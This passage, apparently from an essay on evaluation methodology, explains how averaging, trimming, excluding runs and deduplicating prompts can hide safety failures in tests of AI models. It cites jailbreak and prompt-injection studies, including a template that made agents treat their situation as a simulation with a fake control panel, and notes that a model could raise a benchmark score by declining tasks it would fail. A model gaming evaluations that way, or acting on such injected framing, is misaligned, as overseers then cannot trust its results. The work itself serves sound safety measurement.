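Chouldechova and colleagues then ran their own experiment on two Llama 2 models, with 49 responses per request in every setting. The average success rate for a single response stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose with temperature. As temperature rose, many requests became less likely to succeed while others went from almost no chance of success to a small one, and the average hardly reflected these changes.

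Two sets of requests can have the same success rate for one attempt but very different rates over repeated attempts. In an extreme case, 20 requests out of 100 always succeed and the rest never do, so the success rate is 20% whether each request is tried once or 49 times. If each request instead succeeds a fifth of the time, independently on each attempt, the rate is still 20% for one attempt but practically 100% for 49.

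Measurement can fail even when two tests have the same design. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge detects, and FPR the share of harmless responses that it wrongly flags. The expected published rate is then

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues imagine two systems that both have a true rate of 50%, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The published rates could still average 60% for one and 46% for the other, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on them. False alarms matter most when violations are rare. If a judge detected 90% of the violations in the invented evaluation and wrongly flagged 1% of the safe rollouts, it would report an average rate of about 2.1% instead of the true 1.2%, and nearly half of the rollouts it flagged would be safe.

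A judge's overall accuracy gives little protection against this. A judge that called all 1,000 rollouts safe would be 98.8% accurate and miss every violation. In a small pilot by Reynolds, a model judged 54 outputs and matched Reynolds's labels between 66.7% and 98.1% of the time, depending on the type of label. It matched none of the labels on outputs that Reynolds had marked as risky. Yang and colleagues tested seven automatic judges, and every judge caught a smaller share of unsafe answers under both of their acrostic disguises. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting judge performance separately for each target system and attack method. A test with families needs the same breakdown by family, at least for the families with the worst results.

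Test items can also fail to measure what they should. In one set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts, Chouldechova and colleagues found requests for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten prompts about political activities; seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. A high average on such a set may mean only that the model answers reasonable questions.

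Small technical choices also make results differ between studies. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) ran GCG against Llama 3.1 8B in several reasonable configurations that included a system prompt. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, depending on details such as the chat template and numerical precision. A ten-point gap between two papers could therefore come entirely from the set-up.

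Chouldechova and colleagues do not object to red teaming that only looks for examples of failure, because finding an example does not require estimating a rate. Their conditions are easier to meet within one test than across papers. For example, the July card compares Opus 5 with GPT-5.6 Sol using the same attacks and numbers of attempts. But Anthropic notes that other companies' models ran on public endpoints, which may have included additional safeguards.

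### Uses of the mean

For estimating the total number of violations in ordinary use, the mean is the right statistic, provided that its weights match that use. If family *f* accounts for a share *w_f* of real requests, the expected number of violations in *M* requests is

$$M\sum_f w_f\,r_f.$$

If family A makes up 20% of real use and the other 39 families share the rest equally, the expected violation rate is 7.4%. If family A makes up only 0.1%, the expected rate is 0.34%. The pooled rate of 1.2% is correct if real use is spread evenly over the 40 families. An evaluator can include severity by multiplying each family's rate by a numerical score for the harm a violation causes, although that score is hard to set when the harm is irreversible.

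This can make X the better choice despite its 20% failure rate on hard requests. If only one real request in 1,000 is hard, X commits a violation in about 0.13% of uses and Y in 3%. An operator who can easily undo the damage should prefer X, but one who expects attackers should prefer Y, because attackers will choose the hard requests.

The mean is also less noisy than the maximum. Suppose all 40 families in the invented evaluation had the same true violation rate of 1.2%, and all the rollouts were independent. Across repeated tests, the pooled rate would usually fall between about 0.5% and 1.9%, while the worst-family rate would be 8% or more in roughly three tests out of four. Chance could therefore easily explain family B's two violations in 25 rollouts (8%), but family A's nine in 25 are far too many to be chance, so family A does have a problem.

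## Outlier removal, trimmed averages and excluded runs

Family A's violation rate of 36% is far above those of the other 39 families. Researchers in many fields routinely remove such values before averaging, or use an average that ignores them. In the invented evaluation, the mildest common rule cuts the published rate by about three-quarters, and the others cut it to zero.

### Four rules applied to the family rates

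The *three-standard-deviation rule* discards any value more than three standard deviations from the mean. In a normal distribution, only about 0.3% of values lie that far out. A *trimmed mean* drops a fixed share of the values from each end and averages the rest, so a 10% trimmed mean drops the lowest and highest tenths. The *interquartile mean* is the 25% trimmed mean, or the average of the middle half. The *median* is the middle value, which amounts to trimming almost everything.

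The 40 family rates (36%, 8%, 4% and 37 zeros) have a mean of 1.2% and a standard deviation of 5.8 percentage points, so the limit of three standard deviations above the mean is 18.6%.

| Rule | Families dropped | Resulting rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1.2% (12 of 1,000) |
| Three standard deviations | A | 0.31% (3 of 975) |
| 10% trimmed mean | A, B, C and five families without violations | 0% |
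| Interquartile mean | A, B, C and 17 families without violations | 0% |
| Median | All but the middle two | 0% |

An evaluator who repeats the three-deviation rule until no value lies outside the limit also gets 0%. The first pass removes family A, which makes the standard deviation much smaller, so the second pass removes family B and the third removes family C. Trimming items or single rollouts instead of families also gives 0%.

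The three-deviation rule is also erratic. Suppose a few families fail in every rollout and the rest never fail. If three of the 40 fail, the rule removes all three and the resulting mean is 0%. If four fail, they raise the standard deviation so much that the rule removes none, and the mean is 10%. Trimmed means are more predictable, but they can leave out more failing families. The 10% trimmed mean stays at zero until five families have violations, the interquartile mean until 11 do, and the median until 20 do, no matter how high those families' violation rates are.

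These rules work well for repeated measurements of one quantity. If a laboratory weighs a sample ten times and gets nine readings near 5 grams and one of 50, someone probably misplaced a decimal point, and the median is a better estimate of the weight than the mean. Statisticians call such an estimate robust because a small minority of the values can hardly move it. But the family rates are measurements of 40 different things. Family A's rate can be correct even if it is far from the others, and a robust statistic is poor at detecting failures that occur in only a small minority of families.

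An extreme rate can still be a mistake. For example, a faulty scoring script might mark every rollout in a family as a violation. The evaluator can check by reading the transcripts, and family A has only nine violations to read. If the script was wrong, the evaluator corrects the scores and keeps the family.

### The interquartile mean in reinforcement learning

AI researchers have argued about trimming mainly in reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. Each run usually means training a new agent from scratch. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues noted in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) that five runs on each of about 50 Atari games take more than 1,000 days of GPU time. Most researchers therefore did only three to ten runs per game, and they published a mean or median without any measure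 of uncertainty.

Agarwal and colleagues objected to both the mean and the median. A few games can dominate the mean. On a scale where an average human player scores 1, two of the algorithms they compared scored above 50 on a single game. An algorithm could score zero on nearly half the games without changing its median. The median also varies widely between sets of runs. On a benchmark of 26 games, they found that researchers would need 50 to 100 runs to estimate it well.

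"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" recommends reporting the interquartile mean of all runs on all games together. It resists outliers better than the mean does, and its confidence intervals are much narrower than the median's when runs are few. The paper also recommends plotting the whole distribution of scores alongside it, which shows the bad runs that the interquartile mean leaves out.

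In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) give an example of the rare failures that trimming can hide. They trained agents with DQN, a widely used algorithm, on a simple task called PuddleWorld, and about 5% of the runs ended with very low scores. A researcher who does ten runs will therefore see no bad ones about 60% of the time (0.95 to the tenth power). In one such sample, the average was far too high, and four of the confidence intervals they tried missed the true mean. They needed about 30 runs to estimate the average accurately.

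Patterson and colleagues saw rare catastrophic runs in nearly every environment they tested. In Lunar Lander, some agents flew off into space until the episode ended. In Cliff World, a few learned to jump off the cliff immediately, every time. If such runs make up less than a quarter of the total, an interquartile mean over runs discards them. Patterson and colleagues argue that discarding them ignores the algorithm's shortcomings and gives no clearer picture of it.

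The two groups disagree less than this suggests. Patterson and colleagues accept the interquartile mean for averaging across games, because some Atari games are nearly trivial and others nearly impossible, and neither kind helps compare agents. They say Agarwal and colleagues told them this was the original purpose. But the recommended version pools scores across both runs and games, so a rare disastrous run on an ordinary game can still fall into the lowest quarter of scores, which is discarded.

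Even averaging across families this way is a mistake in safety evaluations. A game that every agent fails is a nuisance when ranking agents, but a safety evaluation should show any family of requests that a system always fails, because that is the most useful thing an attacker could learn about the system.

### Printing the tail next to the average

Researchers who have a good reason to trim can publish the size of the tail alongside the trimmed result. Merrill, Lee and Karger did this in *Is Capability a Liability?* (May 2026), a forecasting study. In one experiment, they showed language models the rising phase of 100 simulated epidemics and asked for forecasts up to 210 steps ahead, by which time a public-health intervention had brought cases down. They compared two sizes of Llama 3.1 before and after the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The table shows how many times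 larger the error was after that training for forecasts 210 steps ahead.

| Summary | 70B model | 405B model |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error | 5.2 × 10¹⁷ times larger | 7.5 × 10³⁴ times larger |
| 10% trimmed mean | 360 times larger | 5.3 × 10¹¹ times larger |
| Median | 1.19 times larger | 33.9 times larger |
| Share of epidemics with an error at least ten times larger | 41% | 63% |

Assistant training made the 70B model's error at least ten times larger for 41 of the 100 epidemics, but the median alone would suggest that the training hardly mattered. The mean can also mislead. For forecasts 90 steps ahead, the mean error grew about 27,000-fold for the 70B model and about 2,000-fold for the 405B model, although the other three measures all show that the 405B model's forecasts worsened more.

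Merrill and colleagues use the trimmed mean in their main table for this experiment because a few absurd forecasts dominate the mean, which reaches 10⁵⁴ for one model. Their reason is sound when errors have no upper limit, and they print the tail share in the same table. They are less careful in one figure, which omits five models because the models' average errors exceeded 100,000 cases, though another figure includes all five.

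A violation rate cannot exceed 100%, so one family out of 40 can add at most 2.5 percentage points to the family average. The main argument for trimming forecast errors therefore barely applies here. An evaluator who still prefers a trimmed mean, perhaps to match earlier work, should report the any-violation rate and the worst-family rate in the same table.

### The median attempt and the best attempt

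Tests of dangerous capabilities raise a related problem, because the extreme value in these tests is a success. In its July 2026 card, Anthropic reports testing whether Claude Opus 5 could run a harmful influence campaign. The fully trained model refused. A "helpful-only" version, which has no safeguards, was well below the capability needed to run a campaign autonomously.

The result of a test like this can depend on how the evaluator combines repeated attempts. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a simulated campaign and completes 10%, 10%, 15%, 15%, 20%, 20%, 25% and 90% of the steps. The median, 17.5%, describes a typical attempt and is the relevant figure if the operator gets only one try. But an operator who can rehearse in private will use the best attempt and discard the rest, so the relevant figure is then 90%.

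Like the any-violation rate, the best result of eight means little without the number of attempts, and a single lucky run can determine it. It also overstates the danger if the operator can't tell a good attempt from a bad one, or if failed attempts get the operator's accounts banned. Publishing all eight results takes one line and lets readers apply whichever assumption fits.

### Runs without a usable result

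Some runs never get a score because the software crashes, the model refuses the task, time runs out, or the grader can't read the answer. Researchers handle these runs very differently, and whether they keep them in the denominator can affect the result as much as the choice of average.

Crashes and outages are common in tests of agents. In *Benchmarks as Software* (November 2026), Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues describe a repaired version of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. To study why agents fail, they kept only runs that ended in a pass, a wrong answer or a timeout. They excluded roughly 27% of the original runs because of infrastructure failures, such as interrupted connections to the model's provider, login errors and crashes of the sandbox (the sealed environment where the agent works).

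That filter is reasonable for a study of ability. A safety test would need more care, because an agent can crash its own sandbox. If the agent deletes system files or fills the disk, the run may show only an infrastructure error, and the filter would then remove the violation along with the run.

Buchanan and colleagues kept the runs that timed out and graded them on whatever state the agent had left. Of the graded timeouts, 11.8% passed. Dropping all timeouts would have removed more than half of the failed runs. In a safety test, an agent that runs out of time may already have caused harm, for example by sending a private file.

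A time limit can also prevent failures from appearing. Patterson and colleagues tested one algorithm on Mountain Car, a standard learning task, with episodes limited to 200, 500 or 10,000 steps. The shorter limits made the average look better and the runs look more alike because they cut the worst episodes short. Likewise, if an evaluator stops an agent after 20 actions, the results will omit any violation it would have committed later.

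Refusals are harder to classify. *BioSecBench-Surveillance* (Bhasin, Flyangolts and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can analyse genetic data from disease surveillance. It ran 16 combinations of model and agent software three times on each of 100 tasks, for about 4,800 runs. It counted timeouts and unreadable answers as failures, on the grounds that an expert using the right method would finish well within the six-hour limit, but it excluded refusals from the score, which left 3,962 runs.

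Refusal rates ranged from zero to nearly a third, so the combinations were scored on different sets of tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 with software called PI and GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's Codex tied for first place at 50.2%. The first was scored on only 83 tasks, and would score 41.7% if the other 17 counted as failures. The second refused 8% to 9% of tasks, and would score about 46% on the same basis. Bhasin and colleagues warn that a model could raise its score by declining the tasks it would probably fail, although they found no sign of this in the models they tested.

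In a test of boundary violations the effect is reversed, because a refusal is usually a safe result. Suppose 400 of the 988 safe rollouts in the invented evaluation were refusals. The violation rate is 1.2% (12 of 1,000) if refusals are included and 2.0% (12 of 600) if they are excluded. The first rate is right for a claim about what happens when users make these requests. The second better describes what the system does once it starts work, which matters if a later version will refuse less. A report that gives the number of refusals lets readers calculate both.

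Graders can also fail to settle a result. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues, September 2026) gives unusually detailed rules for such cases. The researchers, who work for Wajo AI, tested its personal assistant, Fo, against other systems in a simulated world of shops, inboxes and people. They ran each of 294 tasks three times per system. When the simulated world broke down, they reran the task on a clean account and replaced the old run with the new one. When two AI graders disagreed about an email task, the researchers left the result unmeasured and did not rerun it.

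The AI model that played the user made the wrong decision 11% of the time. Olieslagers and colleagues excluded a run only if such a mistake could have changed the result of a test that the run had failed. Because this rule can remove failures but never passes, it favours every system in the comparison, so the researchers recalculated the results in two other ways. Keeping all the runs with these mistakes changed no system's completion or trust rate by more than 0.8 percentage points. Excluding all of them, whether they passed or failed, changed no rate by more than 2 percentage points. The ranking stayed the same both times.

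Few evaluators check their exclusions like this, though it takes little work because it needs no new runs. But the check covers only mistakes by the simulated user. It doesn't show how the result would change if the runs on which the graders disagreed were all scored the same way, and those runs are probably closer than most to the boundary between passing and failing.

### Bounds for missing results

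An evaluator can calculate the largest effect that missing results could have. Let *N* be the number of planned rollouts, *e* the number excluded and *v* the number of violations among the rest. If none of the excluded rollouts was a violation, the rate is at its lowest, and if all of them were, it is at its highest:

$$\frac{v}{N}\;\le\;\text{rate}\;\le\;\frac{v+e}{N}.$$

Suppose 50 of the 1,000 rollouts in the invented evaluation crashed and the evaluator still saw all 12 violations. The usual calculation leaves out the crashed rollouts and gives 12 out of 950, or 1.3%, which assumes that they were like the others. The true rate for all 1,000 could be as low as 1.2% if none of the crashed rollouts would have produced a violation, or as high as 6.2% (62 out of 1,000) if all of them would have. These bounds cover only the uncertainty from the missing results and leave out sampling uncertainty,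 so they aren't a confidence interval.

Even bounds this wide show what a claim depends on. If the developer claimed that fewer than 2% of these rollouts were violations, the claim would be false only if at least eight of the 50 crashed rollouts were violations. That would be a rate of 16%, nearly 13 times the rate in the other 950. Such a high rate is far-fetched if a power cut caused the crashes, but not if commands that the agent ran caused them, and in that case someone should read the logs.

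The effect on the family measures depends on which families had the crashes. If every rollout crashed in two families that otherwise had no violations, the worst-family rate could be anywhere from 36% to 100%, and the any-violation rate could be between 7.5% and 12.5%. If every family lost one or two rollouts, the worst-family rate could be at most 44%, but the any-violation rate could in principle be as high as 100%. The report should therefore give the number of exclusions for each family, not just the total of 50.

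The same arithmetic applies to published results. In the study by Olieslagers and colleagues, each system faced 60 traps three times, for a total of 180 runs. Fo committed 10 violations in 172 measured runs, so its rate over all 180 lies between 5.6% and 10.0%. The same assistant without its guardrails committed 20 in 173, which gives 11.1% to 15.0%. The ranges don't overlap, so the missing runs can't explain the difference. The difference could still be due to chance, because the 95% confidence interval for the improvement in the trust rate includes zero (−0.6 to +13.9 points).

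Sometimes only the reported percentages reveal that runs were excluded. In *HarnessRisk*, Bai, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 128 tasks that contained hidden malicious instructions. They used three random seeds, which made 384 planned runs for each combination of model and agent software. Their formula averages over the runs "evaluated", a number that can differ between seeds. They report an attack success rate of 75.59% for GPT-5.5 with the OpenClaw software. No whole number of successes out of 384 gives that figure, but 288 out of 381 does, and two of the three other rates for this combination also fit 381. Three runs therefore seem to be missing. Including them would make little difference here, since the rate would be between 75.0% and 75.8% whatever their outcomes.

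A safety result would mean little by itself if the evaluation excluded a share of runs as large as Terminal-Bench's 27%. A 1% violation rate in the remaining runs would be compatible with a rate between 0.7% and 27.7% across all runs.

### When to exclude a run

Patterson and colleagues note that scientists who test how rats learn a water maze often leave out animals that keep performing badly. The scientists can justify this because they have identified genes that cause poor performance on such tasks. No comparable knowledge exists about learning algorithms, so Patterson and colleagues advise caution about dropping outliers when evaluating them.

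A workable rule for safety evaluations is to exclude a run only when something outside the tested system prevented a fair test and the evidence for this doesn't depend on the run's score. A provider outage justifies exclusion if the error log shows it, but an unusually high violation rate never does, because the only evidence of a fault is the result itself.

The evaluator should list the acceptable causes for excluding a run in the plan before the first run, then check every run against that list, including the safe ones. If only the violations are checked for technical faults, only violations will be excluded. Even when a run qualifies for exclusion, any violation that happened before the fault still counts. The evaluator then repeats the run with the same item and random seed, and keeps the original on file.

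By this rule, most unfinished runs stay in the analysis. An evaluator scores a timeout on what the agent did before the time ran out, and counts a refusal as safe but lists it separately. If the agent's command caused a crash, the run stays and a person checks the log for a violation. A person also reads any answer that the grader couldn't parse or that two graders scored differently. The evaluator then reports how many results are still missing for each cause and each family, and gives the bounds beside the main rate.

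## Deduplicating prompts, attacks and findings

An excluded run leaves a gap that a careful reader can count. A prompt deleted as a near-copy before the run leaves no gap, even if it was the only prompt in its family that would have made the system fail. Evaluators call this deletion "deduplication", but they use the word for three different operations:

- Before a run, they remove prompts that closely resemble others in the test.
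- When they build a test from a pool of collected attacks, they remove attacks that closely resemble one another.
- After a run, they merge similar violations into a single "finding".

### Similarity thresholds

Deduplication software scores how similar two texts are and flags every pair above a threshold. A common score for wording is *Jaccard similarity*. The software cuts each text into overlapping strings of, for example, eight characters. If *A* and *B* are the sets of strings from the two texts, the score is the number of strings they share divided by the number of different strings in both together. A common score for meaning is the cosine of the angle between the texts' embeddings, *u* and *v*, which is 1 when they point in the same direction:

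$$J=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}\qquad\qquad \cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Suppose an office agent is allowed to send the payroll file to Anna, the company's accountant, but not to Anne, a stranger. The prompts "Send the payroll file to Anna" and "Send the payroll file to Anne" have a Jaccard similarity of 0.89 (ignoring spaces and capitals). Deduplicating at a threshold of 0.80 would delete one of them, possibly the one that tests the rule. "Please email Anna the payroll file" means the same as the first prompt, but their similarity is only 0.22.

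Embeddings catch more rewordings than Jaccard similarity does. *Physics-R1* (2026), which checked collections of physics problems for overlap, gives an example of a paraphrase with a Jaccard similarity of 0.31 and an embedding cosine of 0.91. But embeddings also flag texts that merely share a topic. In one of the collections, every flagged pair with a cosine of at least 0.95 was a close duplicate, but only 1.5% of those between 0.85 and 0.87 were.

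A threshold that works in one study may be wrong for another. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), which looked for test problems in training data, gives a practical cut-off of 0.5 to 0.6 cosine similarity for its own comparisons. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, measured repetition among the tool descriptions in BFCL v4, a test of how well models use software tools. After Afsar removed exact copies, 16.7% of the descriptions had a near-duplicate at a threshold of 0.70, but only 2.7% did at 0.90.

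The order of the prompts can also affect which ones are kept. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) describes a typical procedure, which goes through the questions one at a time and discards any whose cosine similarity with an already accepted question exceeds 0.90. If this procedure treated each family in the invented evaluation as one group of duplicates, it would keep the first prompt in each (A1, B1 and C1), and the violation rate would be 4% (8 of 200 rollouts). If the prompts were in reverse order, the rate would be zero.

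None of these scores measures how a model will respond. *Rethinking LLM Evaluation* (2025) distinguishes redundancy in the text of two prompts from redundancy in how they rank a set of models. The second kind is closer to what a safety evaluator needs to know, but measuring it requires results from models already tested on both prompts, and a new model may respond to the two differently.

### Removing prompts before the run

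Some popular safety tests contain many near-duplicates. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) audited AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. Over 45% of the requests were near-identical to another one at a similarity threshold of 0.95, and over 11% were at 0.99. At 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench was unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample from GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems. In HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, only 16% were duplicates at the same threshold.

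An evaluator could delete only part of the 45%, because one request from each group of duplicates has to stay. Even so, AdvBench has at most about 400 distinct requests at that threshold.

Repeated questions also make a result look more precise than it is. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 200 open-ended questions about chemistry and biology, then checked the questions for overlap. At a Jaccard threshold of 0.80, 38 were redundant, leaving 162 distinct ones. All the redundant questions came from one source of laboratory-protocol questions, and the largest group had 12 near-copies. *FUSE* calculates that an interval that treats all 200 questions as independent is too narrow by a factor of √(200/162), or 1.11.

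That factor may be too small for a plain average, which counts the group of 12 twelve times. If the questions in each group always produced the same result, Jin and colleagues' group sizes would imply a factor of about 1.56, and the 200 questions would carry as much information as 82 independent ones. No correction would be needed if results within a group were unrelated.

Jin and colleagues also write that duplication does not shift the averages in expectation. This holds only if models respond to the repeated questions as they do to the rest, and some models did not. Claude Opus 4.5 refused or returned nothing on 23.0% of the 200 questions, but on 28.4% when each group of near-copies counted as one question. These percentages correspond to 46 of 200 and 46 of 162, so every question that Opus 4.5 did not answer must have had no near-copy. Duplication therefore overstated the model's compliance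 on distinct questions.

Deleting the copies would fix both problems if one prompt could represent its whole group. Golchin and Wetter assume it can, arguing that one refusal or answer is enough to judge a model on the group's shared intent. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) give good reason to doubt this in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*. They tested five models on 370 harmful requests, each in five versions: the original, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect question.

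Depending on the model, between 5.4% and 13.0% of the requests were safe in the original wording but unsafe in at least one other version. On average, testing a single version found about 53% of the requests that were unsafe in any version, and testing three found 85%. No version was the most dangerous for every model, so an evaluator could not have known in advance which one to keep. Run-to-run randomness does not seem to be the cause, because no new request became unsafe when Zhou and colleagues repeated the original wording five times at temperature zero on two of the models.

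Some of the indirect questions softened the request, but excluding versions that changed its intent made little difference. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share of requests that were unsafe in at least one version fell from 27.8% to 25.9%. The models are old, so the exact rates may not apply to current ones. A character-overlap check would miss many of these versions, especially the translations, but software that compares meanings is designed to treat them as duplicates.

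In *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, Heverin (2026) tested 25 rewordings of each of 65 prompts that GPT-4o had refused. Only 4.4% of the rewordings got even partial compliance, but 18 of the 65 prompts had at least one that did. An evaluator who kept one random rewording per prompt would expect about three failures. Some rewordings also changed how much detail the prompt asked for, so not all were true duplicates.

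The same thing happens in the invented evaluation if the evaluator keeps one random item from each family, with all five seeds. The expected violation rate is still 1.2%, because every item in a family has an equal chance of staying. But two of the five items in family A never failed, and neither did four of the five in family B or family C. The chance that the test contains no violations at all is therefore

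$$\frac{2}{5}\times\frac{4}{5}\times\frac{4}{5}=0.256,$$

or about 26%. An evaluator who had that luck would report a perfect score and have no sign that family A was a problem.

### Removing attacks from a pool

Pools of collected attacks contain many near-copies because attackers reuse what works. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition run by Gray Swan in which 464 people attacked 13 models. The organisers removed only exact copies of an attack on the same model and scenario, which left 271,588 attempts and 8,648 successes.

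One group of 63 successful attacks, all from one participant, used nearly identical wording to present the agent's situation as a simulation with a fake control panel. These attacks worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. Counting all 63 gives one person's idea a lot of weight, but deleting 62 of them would hide how widely it works. Dziemian and colleagues kept repeated attempts by people who stuck to one strategy because they considered it unclear how to deduplicate them. An evaluator can avoid the choice by labelling each attack with its template and scenario, then reporting how many templates succeeded and in how many scenarios.

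The prompt-injection benchmark in the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 builds on this competition, with new scenarios. Anthropic deduplicated the attacks, then selected 1,130 that had worked across several models. Its description of the benchmark doesn't include the similarity rule or the number of attacks removed.

Keeping only attacks that have succeeded can change a success rate far more than deduplication does. In the earlier competition, success rates over all attempts ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues then reran 2,679 attacks that had each succeeded at least once, and the rates ranged from 2.5% for Opus 4.5 to 53% for Qwen3 VL. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate over all attempts, but two other models had higher rates on the selected attacks.

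The 0.2% rate for a single attempt against Opus 5 is therefore the chance that an attack known to work on other models also works on this one. The rate would probably be lower across everything participants tried, and could be higher for an attacker who develops attacks against Opus 5 itself.

A filter for transfer also tends to discard attacks that work on only one model. Gray Swan published 95 attacks that succeeded against Qwen but against none of the closed models. These would be of little use for comparing models, but they matter a great deal to anyone who runs an agent on Qwen. The bias differs between models used to collect the attacks and other models. Anthropic warns that its results for Gemini 3.1 Pro are not directly comparable with the others, because that model was included in the competition that produced the attacks.

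### Merging violations into findings

Developers merge violations because they need a list of things to fix, and nine violations with one cause need only one repair. In the invented evaluation, a developer might count each affected family as one finding, which would reduce the 12 violations to three findings.

Reporting those three findings as a share of the 1,000 rollouts gives a rate of 0.3%, a quarter of the pooled rate. This is an error because the numerator counts families and the denominator counts rollouts. The figure also falls as testing increases. If the evaluator used ten seeds instead of five and the system behaved the same way, there would be about 24 violations but still three findings, and the reported rate would be 0.15%. The opposite mismatch, 12 violations over 40 families, gives 30% and exaggerates the problem. The rates with matching units are 12 of 1,000 rollouts (1.2%)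 and 3 of 40 families (7.5%).

Even when the number of findings is reported correctly, it depends on how readily the evaluator merges similar ones. Items A1, B1 and C1 all involve forwarding an attachment, so another evaluator might count them as one finding across three families. Software can also merge too much. *CREDENCE* (2026), which studied how to break text into separate factual claims, used a cosine threshold of 0.92 to detect repeated claims. Lowering it to 0.80 raised the share flagged as redundant by 10 to 11 percentage points and wrongly flagged many distinct claims. At that level, a statement about when a king was born can count as a repeat of one about when he reigned. Descriptions of violations can be wrongly merged in the same way. "The agent emailed the contract to the wrong client" and "the agent emailed the contract to an attacker" share most of their words, but the first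 may describe a careless mistake and the second a successful attack.

A list of findings is safe to publish if each entry gives its violations, rollouts and families, along with the most severe example, because readers can then undo the merging.

### Keeping and weighting every variant

Repeated prompts can distort an average in either direction. Adding two more copies of family A to the invented evaluation would raise the pooled rate from 1.2% to 2.9% (30 of 1,050) without adding any information about other situations. Extra copies of a safe family would lower the rate.

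The family-averaged rate gives every family the same weight, so it corrects this without deleting anything. It stays at 1.2% if the evaluator labels the pasted copies as part of family A.

Medical researchers face the same choice in trials that assign whole clusters, such as clinics or schools, to a treatment. The *CRT-Estimands Framework*, a consensus guide to such trials, distinguishes an average that counts every participant equally from one that counts every cluster equally. *Demystifying estimands in cluster-randomised trials* describes how to estimate the second by weighting each participant by one over the size of the cluster, and how to calculate standard errors that allow for clustering. Picking one random member from each cluster also gives every cluster equal weight, as *Methods for Observed-Cluster Inference When Cluster Size Is Informative* explains. Keeping one random item per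 family therefore estimates the same average as weighting, but discards most of the data.

Deleting variants by a rule other than chance can shift the average. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote five prompts per family for *Humanity's First Exam*, a test of how reliably models do simple tasks, and then dropped one to make the families uniform. They dropped a variant that a quality check had flagged or, if there was none, the redundant variant with the highest pass rate. This rule suits a test designed to expose unreliability, but it raises the measured failure rate. The table shows how this rule and several others affect the invented evaluation.

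| Treatment | Calculation | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every item | 12 of 1,000 rollouts | 1.2% |
| Keep one random item per family | 0 to 8 of 200 rollouts | 0% to 4%, averaging 1.2% |
| Drop the safest item in each family | 12 of 800 rollouts | 1.5% |
| Drop the item with the most violations in each family | 4 of 800 rollouts | 0.5% |
| Merge violations into findings, keep rollouts as the denominator | 3 findings over 1,000 rollouts | 0.3% |

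An evaluator limited to 200 rollouts can keep every variant by cutting repeated runs instead of wordings. This addresses cost, the main objection to keeping every variant. Running all 200 items once gives between one and five violations, depending on which of the five seeds is used. At least one violation always appears because item A1 fails on every run. If every item failed only occasionally, repeated runs would be about as useful as extra wordings.

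Exact copies are easier to handle. Two identical prompts are one item, so the evaluator can merge them and count the second set of results as extra rollouts. The evaluator has to look for copies across the whole test. In an earlier version of the study, Afsar looked only within each file, and the missed copies across files inflated one result by fourteen percentage points.

The safest way to use similarity software on near-copies is to have it suggest which prompts belong to the same family and have a person confirm the labels before the run. Evaluators who still have to delete some near-copies should publish the similarity measure, the threshold, the rule for choosing which prompt to keep, and the number removed from each family.

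## Worst-case metrics for each family

Once every item has a family label, an evaluator can count how many families failed at all and measure how badly the worst one failed. Let family *f* have *n_f* rollouts, of which *v_f* are violations, and let there be *F* families. Then

$$\text{any-violation rate}=\frac{1}{F}\sum_f \mathbf{1}[v_f\ge 1]\qquad\qquad \text{worst-family rate}=\max_f \frac{v_f}{n_f}$$

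where the bracketed term is 1 if the family had at least one violation and 0 if it had none. In the invented evaluation these are 3/40 (7.5%) and 9/25 (36%).

Reliability tests use pass^k, the probability that all *k* runs of an item succeed. An evaluator who has run the item *n* times and seen *c* safe runs can estimate it by imagining that someone draws *k* of those *n* runs at random, without putting any back. The chance that all *k* are safe is

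$$\text{pass}^k=\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}=\prod_{i=0}^{k-1}\frac{c-i}{n-i}.$$

Item C1 was safe in four of five runs, so its pass^2 is 4/5 × 3/4, or 60%. Squaring the observed 80% gives 64% instead. For pass^4, the formula above gives 20%, while raising 80% to the fourth power gives 41%. Raising the observed rate to a power gives estimates that are too high on average, because the rate varies by chance and the power turns that variation into an upward bias. The formula is right on average, but it works only if *k* is no larger than *n*, so it can't estimate pass^10 from five runs.

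For a family, the evaluator multiplies the values for its items *j*:

$$\text{family pass}^k(f)=\prod_j \text{pass}^k(f,j).$$

This is the probability that every item in the family is safe in all of its *k* runs. Subtracting the average over families from 100% gives the expected any-violation rate at *k* runs per item, so an evaluator can use it to estimate what a result would have been with fewer runs. The table shows this conversion for the invented evaluation, whose pooled rate averages 1.2% in every row.

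| Runs per item (*k*) | Rollouts per family | Average family pass^k | Expected any-violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 96.00% | 4.00% |
| 2 | 10 | 94.75% | 5.25% |
| 3 | 15 | 93.75% | 6.25% |
| 4 | 20 | 93.00% | 7.00% |
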